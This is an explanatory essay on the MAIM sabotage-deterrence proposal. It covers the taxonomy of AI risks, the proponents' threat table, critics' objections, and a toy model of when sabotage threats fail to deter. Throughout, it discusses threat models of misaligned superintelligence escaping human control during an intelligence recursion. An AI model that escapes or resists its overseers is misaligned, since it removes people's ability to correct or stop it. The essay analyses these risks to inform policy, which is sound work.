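# Which AI risks mutual sabotage deterrence can address: loss of control, misuse and monopoly of power

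## The sabotage proposal and the kinds of AI risk

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping powerful states from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would threaten to disable any foreign AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and would hold back from such a bid itself because it expects the same treatment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the term in March 2025 in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM is the best-known form of sabotage deterrence, which means restraining a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it.

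Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, at the time. Besides deterrence, their plan for national security has two parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes for general readers. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors, a term they use for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Competitiveness includes domestic chip manufacturing and the military use of AI.

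The sabotage proposal concerns two or more great powers, in practice the United States and China, when one of them appears to be close to superintelligence. Its proponents worry most about one warning sign, an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this fully automated research from the present practice of human researchers working with AI tools. That distinction may become harder to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the early stages of self-reinforcing progress as arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

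The argument that MAIM can address more than one kind of danger rests on the motives of the state that is behind. If the leading state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the leader may be able to develop weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including some that neutralize nuclear arsenals. If the leader loses control, the system endangers everybody, including the state that is behind. That state has a motive for sabotage in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which will happen.

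The argument establishes only a motive, and governments may not feel it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They also see little sign that China is determined to race for it, whereas a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. They guess that attitudes would harden quickly if one side's AI systems were clearly improving themselves fast. A rival might then risk even nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

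MAIM's escalation ladder, a series of responses of rising severity, starts with espionage and moves through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and strikes on datacenters to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja see early, limited interventions partly as a way to warn a rival that it is causing alarm and that worse may follow. *Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, adds a more practical reason for starting with milder methods. The deterring state may not know whether they work, and it has to try them to find out whether it needs harsher ones.

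### Accidents, misuse and structure

The MAIM proposal responds to quite different kinds of danger, which a taxonomy from 2019 helps to separate. At that time, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division was incomplete.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse as the unethical use of AI by people, most clearly when those people are malicious. For example, a criminal might automate phishing with faked voices, or an attacker might turn a self-navigating drone into a flying bomb. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back,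 at the incentives and relations between actors that made that step likely. They called this the structural perspective, and structural risk is the danger that comes from those incentives and relations.

Their illustration is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or hardly at all. One prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, is that this helped cause a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons. On this view, the railways contributed to the war by changing what cautious governments felt they had to do, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

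A rough way to tell the categories apart is to ask whose behavior would have to change for the danger to go away. For misuse, it is the malicious user, who needs a different motive or must lose access to the tool. For an accident, it is the engineer, who needs more patience or skill. For a structural risk, changing any one actor's behavior would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it is often more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

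Three dangers are at issue in the debate about MAIM, and each has a natural home in this scheme.

Misaligned superintelligence is mostly an accident risk. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it, and loss of control follows when it acts against their intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. The AI needn't be hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources they need.

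Terrorists or a pariah state using AI to make a biological weapon, or to attack a power grid, is misuse in the plainest sense.

A monopoly of power, a lead in AI so large that one state can impose its will on all others, is mostly a structural risk. Even if the leading state's intentions are entirely peaceful, its rivals can't verify that, and they can't be sure of its next government. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. Replacing the leading state's president or chief engineer would not remove its rivals' fear. The risk also involves misuse if the state goes on to subjugate others with its new weapons, because it would then be using AI to do deliberate harm on a very large scale.

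Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of an AI race differently, into being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. This list adds war and no longer treats rogue actors as a separate category. War between great powers that misjudge each other's AI is an almost purely structural risk. It is especially relevant to MAIM because sabotage could itself start a war.

The categories overlap, as an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe shows. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They were afraid that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking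 of cutting the self-driving unit. Career worries and market pressure had led to what first looked like a straightforward technical accident.

The same thing could happen with superintelligence. A state that fears it is losing a race has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and if its system then escapes control, the disaster is an accident with a structural cause. A regulator can in principle change the incentives for companies, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that no authority exists that could do so for states.

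Hendrycks and colleagues note that control over AI can be lost structurally, intentionally or by accident. Structural loss is gradual, as people hand over one decision after another to automated systems until they can no longer manage without them. Intentional loss happens when a rogue actor sets an AI loose to do harm, and accidental loss happens when a recursion moves too fast for the people supervising it. Loss of control therefore falls under all three headings of the taxonomy, and a measure that works against a runaway recursion may do nothing about the gradual handover of decisions.

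Negligence is another awkward case. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed catastrophes caused by negligence between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, pointed out that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. A government that starts a recursion knowing that it might lose control would belong in this middle ground. A deterrent threat can't prevent a pure mishap, but it can influence someone's choice to run a risk, and much of what people call accidents in this debate would begin with such a choice.

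According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, analysts can reserve the word "structural" for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but they should then expect the category to have vague boundaries. The labels above are therefore best read as naming the most important cause in each case.

### Denial, punishment and the nuclear comparison

Deterrence can discourage an act in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Patrick Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of people who fit an anti-theft device to a parked car and leave no valuables inside, so that a thief sees little to gain and moves on. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond the failure of the act. The threat of prison, for example, can deter a thief even when the car is easy to steal.

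MAIM is fundamentally a form of denial. A state racing for superintelligence is meant to expect its project to break down before it succeeds. The threat changes higher up the escalation ladder. A strike on a datacenter denies the rival its project, but it also destroys hardware worth billions of dollars that the rival would have kept had it stopped. At the top, where the response extends to wider hostilities and targets unrelated to AI, MIRI finds that the threat has become punishment rather than denial.

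Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on punishment. Under MAD, one side attacks and the other retaliates with its surviving weapons. Retaliation can't restore the cities that the first strike destroyed, so it is useful only if the attacker expects it beforehand. Under MAIM, the threatened state acts before the event it fears, and successful sabotage prevents that event. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves stress this difference. They write that MAD is about retaliation while MAIM is about preemption, and that the closer parallel is the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

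In their view, a state that relies on MAIM therefore doesn't need forces that can survive an attack and strike back. They also think nobody needs to establish who carried out the sabotage, since the prospect of a ruined project is a deterrent no matter who would ruin it. Their goal for MAIM is more modest than what MAD has achieved. They want it to hold off a destabilizing push for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

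However, a government that preempts has to act on a possibly mistaken estimate of what its rival is about to build, whereas one that retaliates is responding to something that has already happened. Michael Mazarr argues on these grounds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the policy research organization RAND, that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He maintains that peace held then because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing practice. He also doubts that superintelligence will arrive at one recognizable moment. Without such a moment, the deterring state would have no clear occasion to act.

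Hendrycks and Khoja fairly answer part of this objection by arguing that a scheme built on preemption does not fail merely because it lacks the features of one built on retaliation. But if MAIM works by a different mechanism from MAD, the decades in which MAD kept the peace are not much evidence that MAIM would.

Mazarr reads MAIM as a way of mitigating all three dangers, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the idea to a general audience, describes it as restricting the ambitions of "rivals and malicious actors". The MAIM proposal's own table of threats and responses is more selective. Deterrence needs an opponent who can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change course. A government seeking a monopoly of power fits that description. An AI that has already escaped human control probably does not, according to *Preserving security in a world with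 powerful AI* (2025), so the threat would have to work earlier, on the people building it. A terrorist group can weigh costs, but it may have no large AI project to disable. This leaves open whether one threat can act on all three dangers, and how it would affect each.

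## Which risks the proposal's authors assign to sabotage deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present deterrence through MAIM as only part of the answer to AI risk. The paper names three threats (rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI) and proposes three responses (deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness). It assigns one response to rogue actors, two to rival states and all three to uncontrolled AI.

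### Six threats and three responses

The division is clearest in a table in which they break the three threats into six and give each one a response.

| Threat | What could happen | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting basis of economic power | AI does more and more of the work, so a country's wealth comes to depend on its supply of AI chips. | Competitiveness |
| Destabilizing superweapons | A state uses very capable AI to invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. | Deterrence |
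| Terrorism | Terrorists use AI to make a bioweapon or to hack critical infrastructure. | Nonproliferation |
| Erosion of control | People hand one decision after another to AI until they can't manage without it. | Competitiveness |
| Unleashed AI agents | Somebody deliberately sets an AI loose to do harm. | Nonproliferation |
| Loss of recursion control | AI systems design their successors too fast for people to supervise, and nobody can control the result. | Deterrence |

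Deterrence covers superweapons and loss of recursion control, two of the six risks. Both would probably come from a large project to build superintelligence, which another state could hope to find and disable.

The fear of a monopoly of power appears in the superweapons row. Hendrycks announced the paper in a post of March 5, 2025, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), in which he concedes that a state probably could not dictate to the whole world without first undermining mutual assured destruction, which he calls "a high bar" (Hendrycks, 2025). He described how AI might do this in an episode of the Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). For example, AI might make the oceans transparent enough to reveal nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or help to design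 a missile defense that works.

Hendrycks and colleagues address the economic side of rivalry between states through competitiveness rather than deterrence. Hendrycks told Frazier that chips are the main American advantage over China, but that their supply chain ends in Taiwan. He said many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20 percent or more. Threatening to disable Chinese AI projects would not reduce this dependence on Taiwan, but building chip factories in the United States or allied countries would.

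Hendrycks and colleagues divide loss of control more finely than any other threat, with a different response for each of its three forms. Their response to the gradual form is competitiveness, under which they include legal constraints on AI agents, care in bringing AI into military command, and measures against the disruption that rapid automation could cause. These measures are at least aimed at societies that are handing over too much control to AI. They did not propose MAIM as a way to keep people in charge of a heavily automated economy.

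### Why rogue actors fall outside

The table is based on the idea that deterrence constrains superpowers' intentions and nonproliferation constrains rogue actors' capabilities. A superpower already has chips, researchers and datacenters that other states can't easily take away, so those states try to deter it from using them to seek dominance. Terrorists may be impossible to deter, but they depend on chips and model weights made by others, who can refuse to supply them.

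This division isn't exact, because successful sabotage also removes a superpower's capability, at least for a while. But Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat to make sabotage unnecessary, and a threat can only influence intentions.

Hendrycks writes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that powerful countries can deter each other in various ways, "but nonstate actors cannot be subject to ...". He told Frazier that he uses "rogue actors" as shorthand for terrorists and for others who are imprudent, not very rational, or unconcerned about their own survival. Under that definition, his conclusion follows almost automatically, because a threat deters only people who care about the consequences.

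Pariah states are harder to place because their governments usually want to survive and so might respond to threats, but Hendrycks still groups them with terrorists. The Daily Caller News Foundation, reporting on the strategy, lists terrorists, criminal networks and "random states" together as those whom nonproliferation should keep from advanced AI. In the same report, Hendrycks describes the danger of attackers running 100,000 hacking AIs at once against critical infrastructure. Deterrence therefore applies to a few great powers, and nonproliferation applies to all the actors, including some states, that the great powers would jointly prefer to keep weak.

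Hendrycks draws the same distinction in his advice on security. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* he recommends that AI companies protect themselves against nonstate attackers and disloyal insiders, which corresponds to level 3 or 4 on a five-level scale. He considers level 5, protection against a hostile state, a "remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial. He treats chips similarly. He writes that denying them to powerful countries may be worth considering, but the paper concentrates on denying large amounts of computing power to rogue states and nonstate groups. Powerful countries share an interest in that, just as the United States has an interest in Russia keeping track of its own fissile material.

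The podcast also contains the most direct evidence that the proposal leaves misuse out of MAIM. Frazier suggested that an AI system superhuman only at cyberattacks or at creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks answered that it would depend on the capability. He called biological weapons a "poor man's atom bomb", very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower. He thought superpowers would have reason to cooperate to stop the capability from spreading, but not necessarily to sabotage one another. He allowed that some kinds of cyber capability might give them a reason for sabotage.

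Suppose a Chinese company trained a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. On Hendrycks's account, the sensible American response would be to help China keep the model away from terrorists, not to strike the company's datacenter. MAIM would become relevant only if the company seemed close to superintelligence.

Great powers can also misuse AI, for instance by using it to attack each other's power grids. Hendrycks mentions that a form of deterrence already applies here, since China could probably take down part of the American grid but would expect the United States to retaliate in kind. Even where this deterrence works, it is separate from MAIM, because it threatens retaliation for using a weapon, while MAIM is aimed at the building of an AI system.

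### The awkward place of recursion safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues assign only some loss-of-control risks to deterrence. They argue that a stalemate between the great powers would curtail many of the ways in which people could lose control of AI. "Many" is reasonable, since they assign gradual and deliberate loss of control to other parts of the strategy. Their table assigns the remaining kind, loss of recursion control, to deterrence, but an appendix that proposes ways to measure progress puts safeguards for an intelligence recursion under nonproliferation.

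The paper's structure partly explains this. Its discussion of nonproliferation includes a part on the technical safety of AI models, which covers both malicious use and loss of control. This grouping makes some sense because engineers have to build safeguards against both into the models. But nonproliferation ordinarily means keeping dangerous things away from dangerous people, which doesn't include keeping control of one's own AI, so a reader who takes the heading literally will look for the recursion safeguards in the wrong place.

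The table and the appendix can still be consistent if deterrence is meant to stop a hurried recursion in the near term and the safeguards are meant for a careful one later. This reading fits a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues write that geopolitical events may prevent near-term attempts at a recursion. If humanity later chooses to attempt one, they want it to happen in a controlled environment, after long preparation and without the competitive pressure that makes people accept high risks.

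On what seems the most charitable reading, the claim about loss of control is only that MAIM might buy time and remove some of the pressure to hurry. It would not make a superintelligence easier to control, and it would not help a state that starts a recursion anyway and finds its safeguards too weak.

Hendrycks told Frazier that states would try to forestall superintelligence unless it was developed under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project or a clear agreement to share the benefits. He expected that to happen much later. Such an agreement would ease the fear of a monopoly much more than the fear of losing control, since a jointly owned system can also escape human control.

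### Changes in wording during 2025

According to the executive summary that Hendrycks posted on March 5, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects" to survive. The expert version, a longer edition of the paper first posted on March 7 and revised on April 14, says instead that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The wording seems to have changed in the first few days, not in the April revision.

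In the later wording, states threaten sabotage instead of carrying it out, and the target narrows from competing projects to destabilizing ones. The narrower target limits MAIM's scope. Every Chinese AI company competes with American ones, but only a project that endangers the balance of power or everybody's safety would now justify a threat. An ordinary commercial model would not, even if a criminal could misuse it.

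Hendrycks and colleagues didn't apply the revision everywhere. The April version's abstract still describes a regime in which rivals respond to a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage". In it, they warn of a ruptured balance of power, war between great powers, and rogue actors with AI hackers and virologists, but don't mention loss of control. Somebody who read only the abstract would conclude that deterrence is meant to prevent monopoly, that nonproliferation is meant to stop terrorists, and that the paper doesn't address loss of control.

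The revision did not resolve a more basic ambiguity about whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". But less than two weeks after the paper's release, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he wasn't claiming China currently talked in these terms. One early reader, who admired the paper and promoted it on the forum where Hendrycks had announced it, complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as bound to happen.

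Which risks MAIM can be said to address depends on whether it is a forecast or a recommendation. If it is a forecast, its scope depends on what governments fear, and they may fear a foreign project for mistaken reasons. A recommendation is harder to justify, because it requires showing that the threat of sabotage would reduce each risk. Evidence that states would want to sabotage a runaway project is good support for the forecast but only a first step toward justifying the recommendation.

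The recommendation had become more prominent by September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics. They wrote that states would be inclined toward sabotage anyway, and presented MAIM as a set of measures to turn that inclination into a more stable form of deterrence. Their case rests on two dangers of an intelligence recursion. They call it "the most plausible path to AI dominance" and also "a plausible path to losing control" of superintelligence.

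Hendrycks and Khoja give dominance more weight than loss of control. They put it first, and their moral defense of sabotage depends on it. Critics at RAND had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that the threat is a form of self-defense against it. They don't make the same argument about a state that merely risks losing control of its AI through recklessness, but they say that even that state's allies would have reason to be gravely concerned. American allies might welcome or at least tolerate an American monopoly of power, but they would be no safer than anyone else from an AI that had escaped.

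Hendrycks and Khoja never mention terrorists or nonproliferation. They may regard terrorism as a problem for another part of the strategy, but the omission is weak evidence of this because they were answering objections to the deterrence part.

### How other accounts describe the claim

The organizations around Hendrycks mostly divide the risks the same way. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety bases the motive for sabotage on the two possible outcomes of a superintelligence project, keeping control of the AI or losing it. It then says that deterrence may constrain states but that national security "also requires" keeping AI capabilities from terrorists.

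The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, was less careful about loss of control. Its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* lists the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous AI among the problems that the paper describes, but it connects deterrence only with a state's "aggressive pursuit of AI dominance". The closest it comes to a solution for control is a mention of legal frameworks for AI agents, under competitiveness.

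Critics also tend to treat fear of a rival's dominance as the motive for sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reconstructs the argument from the premise that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, introduces it by asking what a country might do on learning that its rivals were about to gain new ways of warfare "and other forms of dominance". Starting with dominance is reasonable given the abstract, but an objection to that argument, such as that no state could gain so large a lead, doesn't address the fear that a project will get out of control.

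Researchers who worry most about loss of control have described the motive for sabotage in similar terms. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher describe mutual threats of sabotage as one of several possible futures. They suggest that states might interfere with each other's AI projects because progress in AI could upset the balance of power and give someone a decisive military advantage. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI (roughly human-level AI) could completely dominate the losers. They still think carefully designed deterrence may be better than racing, partly because they expect a race to make catastrophes more likely. If they are right about dominance, the case for deterrence must rest more on the other dangers of a race.

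The proponents come closest to claiming that MAIM addresses all three dangers with the phrase about malicious actors in their TIME essay. They refer to *Superintelligence Strategy* there as their own paper, so the phrase is not a journalist's misunderstanding. Even so, it is weak evidence that they make this claim. In the next sentence they say the United States must threaten any rival's destabilizing AI project, "especially those aiming for superintelligence", and very few malicious actors have such a project. Two paragraphs later they discuss keeping computing power out of "the hands of dangerous people", for which they rely on export controls and chip tracking.

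Mazarr's reading of MAIM as a remedy for all three dangers is therefore broader than anything its proponents have argued for at length. The reading is understandable because Hendrycks and colleagues claim that their whole strategy addresses all three, and MAIM is its best-known part.

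## How a threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain an AI project

For MAIM to restrain an AI project, a rival state has to notice the project, judge it dangerous, threaten to disable it and be able to carry out the threat. The state building the AI then has to decide that holding back is better than carrying on. If any of these steps fails, the project continues. The last step is the hardest to secure, because a rival can sincerely want to stop a project, and be able to damage it, without giving the builder enough reason to abandon it.

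### Seven conditions

In April 2025, MIRI's David Abecassis listed seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn from general writing on the subject. He illustrates them with the United States' effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. The red line is the start of a large attack, and the threat combines possible American military intervention with severe economic penalties.

Any deterrent threat has to meet all seven conditions. Whether MAIM can meet them depends partly on the danger it is meant to prevent.

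| Condition | Does the danger make a difference? |
|---|---|
| The builder can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. | Yes. Fully automated AI research may be a necessary step toward dominance, but a terrorist could do harm with a model that already exists. |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line. | Yes. A huge project is easier to watch than a small group. |
| The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly. | Not much. Any threat needs a line that the other side understands. |
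| The builder believes that the deterring state is able to act. | Partly. Monopoly and loss of control would come from the same kind of project, so the same methods apply to both. |
| The builder believes that the deterring state is willing to act. | Yes. Willingness depends on how much harm that state expects to suffer. |
| The threatened cost outweighs the builder's net gain. | Yes. A government may badly want dominance, but no government wants to lose control of its AI. |
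| The builder responds to costs and benefits. | Only where the danger comes from a different kind of actor, such as a terrorist group. |

MIRI sees the red line as MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion as the line, but a rival that waits for one is reacting about as late as it can. If the recursion moves fast enough, the rival may not identify it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. Delaney also thinks that would probably be long enough for China to notice and respond, although an algorithmic breakthrough could catch it by surprise.

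Another difficulty, besides speed, is that AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, so a builder can approach a recursion in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. According to MIRI, drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, doesn't solve this. A model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

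Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond to violations it can't detect, and it could detect them only after the threat had secured inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the complaint that MAIM's threshold is vague by arguing that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but a weaker one to the problem of monitoring. The United States would certainly notice if its power grid went down, whereas a recursion could begin inside a foreign datacenter without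 any outward sign.

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Both are easier to observe than what a model can do. But states would then have to forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time, which the MAIM proposal is meant to avoid.

### Why the rival has a reason to act either way

A rival that notices a project has to decide whether the project is dangerous enough to justify a threat. Proponents argue that the rival has a reason to act whether or not the builder keeps control of a superintelligence, because a builder in control could dominate the rival and a loss of control would endanger everyone.

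The argument depends unusually little on views about AI safety. An official who thinks a superintelligence will be easy to control should worry about foreign dominance, and a colleague who thinks it will be impossible to control should worry about the AI itself, so both can support the same threat of sabotage.

The argument assumes that the builder will not both keep control of its AI and leave the rival reasonably secure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the possibility that a state with a decisive AI advantage would use it to undermine another country's survival. Foreign governments might be extremely concerned about this even if nuclear deterrence proved too hard to overcome, and their beliefs matter more for deterrence than the real probability of trampling.

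*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds the two outcomes into a formal model of a race between a leader and a follower. If the leader builds AGI that serves the leader's aims, it dominates the follower in every domain. If the leader fails to align the AI, the follower suffers the full cost of the resulting ruin. The paper compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state considering a first strike would need a prize worth at least

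V* = (I + (1 − π)K) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, K is the destruction if it doesn't, and I is the cost of trying. Suppose that π is 0.1, K is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize would have to be worth 9,100. If better-protected missiles reduced π to 0.01, it would have to be worth 100,000. A secure ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. The follower in an AGI race has no such protection, because once the leader has finished, nothing that the follower can do in retaliation will restore its position.

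The paper treats this as a failure of deterrence, whereas the proponents of MAIM use much the same two outcomes to argue for deterrence. They can do so because they have the threat apply earlier, before the leader finishes. But the two outcomes only give the follower a reason to act, and it might race rather than sabotage. Racing could protect it against a foreign monopoly but would not stop the leader's AI from escaping. Sabotage would address both dangers if it worked.

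### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows how a threat can be credible and still fail. All the values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the builder loses control of the finished AI | 0.1 |
| D | Harm to the rival if the builder keeps control | 60 |
| X | Harm to the rival if the builder loses control | 100 |
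| s | Chance that sabotage stops the project | 0.5 |
| E | Cost of sabotage to the rival, including the risk of retaliation | 20 |
| V | Builder's gain if it finishes and keeps control | 100 |
| L | Builder's loss if it finishes and loses control | 100 |
| C | Builder's cost if sabotage stops the project | 10 |

The rival should carry out its threat when

s × ((1 − q)D + qX) > E.

The expression in the outer parentheses is the harm the rival should expect from a finished project, here 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64. Sabotage that works half the time prevents 32 of that on average and costs 20, so the rival has good reason to act and the builder should take the threat seriously.

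The value of q matters little here, as the argument by cases implies. Sabotage would prevent harm of 30 if the builder were certain to keep control and 50 if it were certain to lose control, and both figures are more than 20. This result depends on D being fairly large, so the case for sabotage is weaker if the builder would gain only a small lead.

The builder has a different calculation. It gives up the project only when

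sC > (1 − s) × ((1 − q)V − qL).

A finished project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 to the builder. The builder has an even chance of finishing, for an expected gain of 40, and an even chance of failing and losing 10, for an expected loss of 5. Since 5 is much less than 40, the builder keeps racing.

If C stays at 10, sabotage would have to succeed more than about 89 percent of the time to change the builder's mind. But the rival has reason to attack once the chance of success is above about 31 percent. Between those two figures, each government acts sensibly given its own interests and the threat is entirely believable, but the result is sabotage instead of restraint.

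The other way to deter the builder is to raise C. If sabotage succeeds half the time, C would have to be above 80, eight times its value in the example. Wasted work on the project is unlikely to account for that much, so the rival would have to threaten other things the builder values. The threat would then be one of punishment rather than denial. MIRI notes that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial may not deter the builder unless the project is almost certain to fail.

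The builder can also raise the rival's cost of sabotage. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state attacks its AI infrastructure. In the example, raising the rival's cost from 20 to 35 would make sabotage not worth attempting. Deterring such attacks is an ordinary aim for a national security policy, but success would remove the restraint that MAIM is supposed to place on the American project.

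### Why the builder may carry on

In a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply to critics, the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his co-authors argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own AI program as by having it sabotaged, since it ends up without the program either way. In the model, this means C is close to zero. The builder then has almost nothing to lose by trying, so even a 99 percent chance of failure won't deter it.

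That is probably too strong, because a builder that stops early saves money and hardware that it would lose in an attack. But the model also makes deterrence look easier than it is by assuming that a builder which holds back ends up no worse off than before. If the builder instead expects its rival to overtake it whenever it doesn't finish first, and counts this as a loss of 60, sabotage would have to succeed about 93 percent of the time to deter it. MIRI describes the motive in similar terms, as the belief that a rival might get there first or that superintelligence is the only route to lasting security.

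Leaders don't necessarily go by averages, and many are averse to risk. MIRI accepts that a high chance of losing a very large investment might put off a cautious government even when the expected return is favorable. This is the best reason to think the numbers above make deterrence look harder than it is. But private companies do most AI development, and a government may let them continue for fear that intervening would spoil its chance of winning.

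The builder also has to believe the threat is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that this depends largely on whether the builder believes its rival considers advanced AI extremely dangerous or decisive. They conclude that MAIM can work only if the important governments already believe in it. A rival that privately fears superintelligence will not deter the builder if the builder thinks the rival regards AI as ordinary business.

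How willing governments would be to act on such a threat is very uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports that experts differ dramatically on the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but easier if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. A role-playing exercise at RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), provides a little evidence. A simulated national security advisor led participants through an AI crisis, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This suggests that willingness to act depends on what people believe, as the model assumes, but people in an exercise don't have to live with the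 consequences of their choices.

Mazarr also argues that a builder that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the builder a reason to hurry as well as a reason to stop.

Game theory offers some support for the pessimists. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. In this basic model, both therefore sabotage, and the threat of sabotage restrains neither. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment.

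### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Much therefore depends on s, the chance that sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently very vulnerable. The most advanced ones need hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacenters so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best chips for months or years. A builder could protect itself against all this, but doing so would take considerable time and effort that it could otherwise spend on staying competitive.

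These are good reasons to expect that sabotage could do damage, but they don't establish that it could stop a determined state. MIRI points out that developers who notice interference with a model's training can go back to an earlier version, and that one attack would have difficulty reaching everything because organizations run different hardware in different places. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

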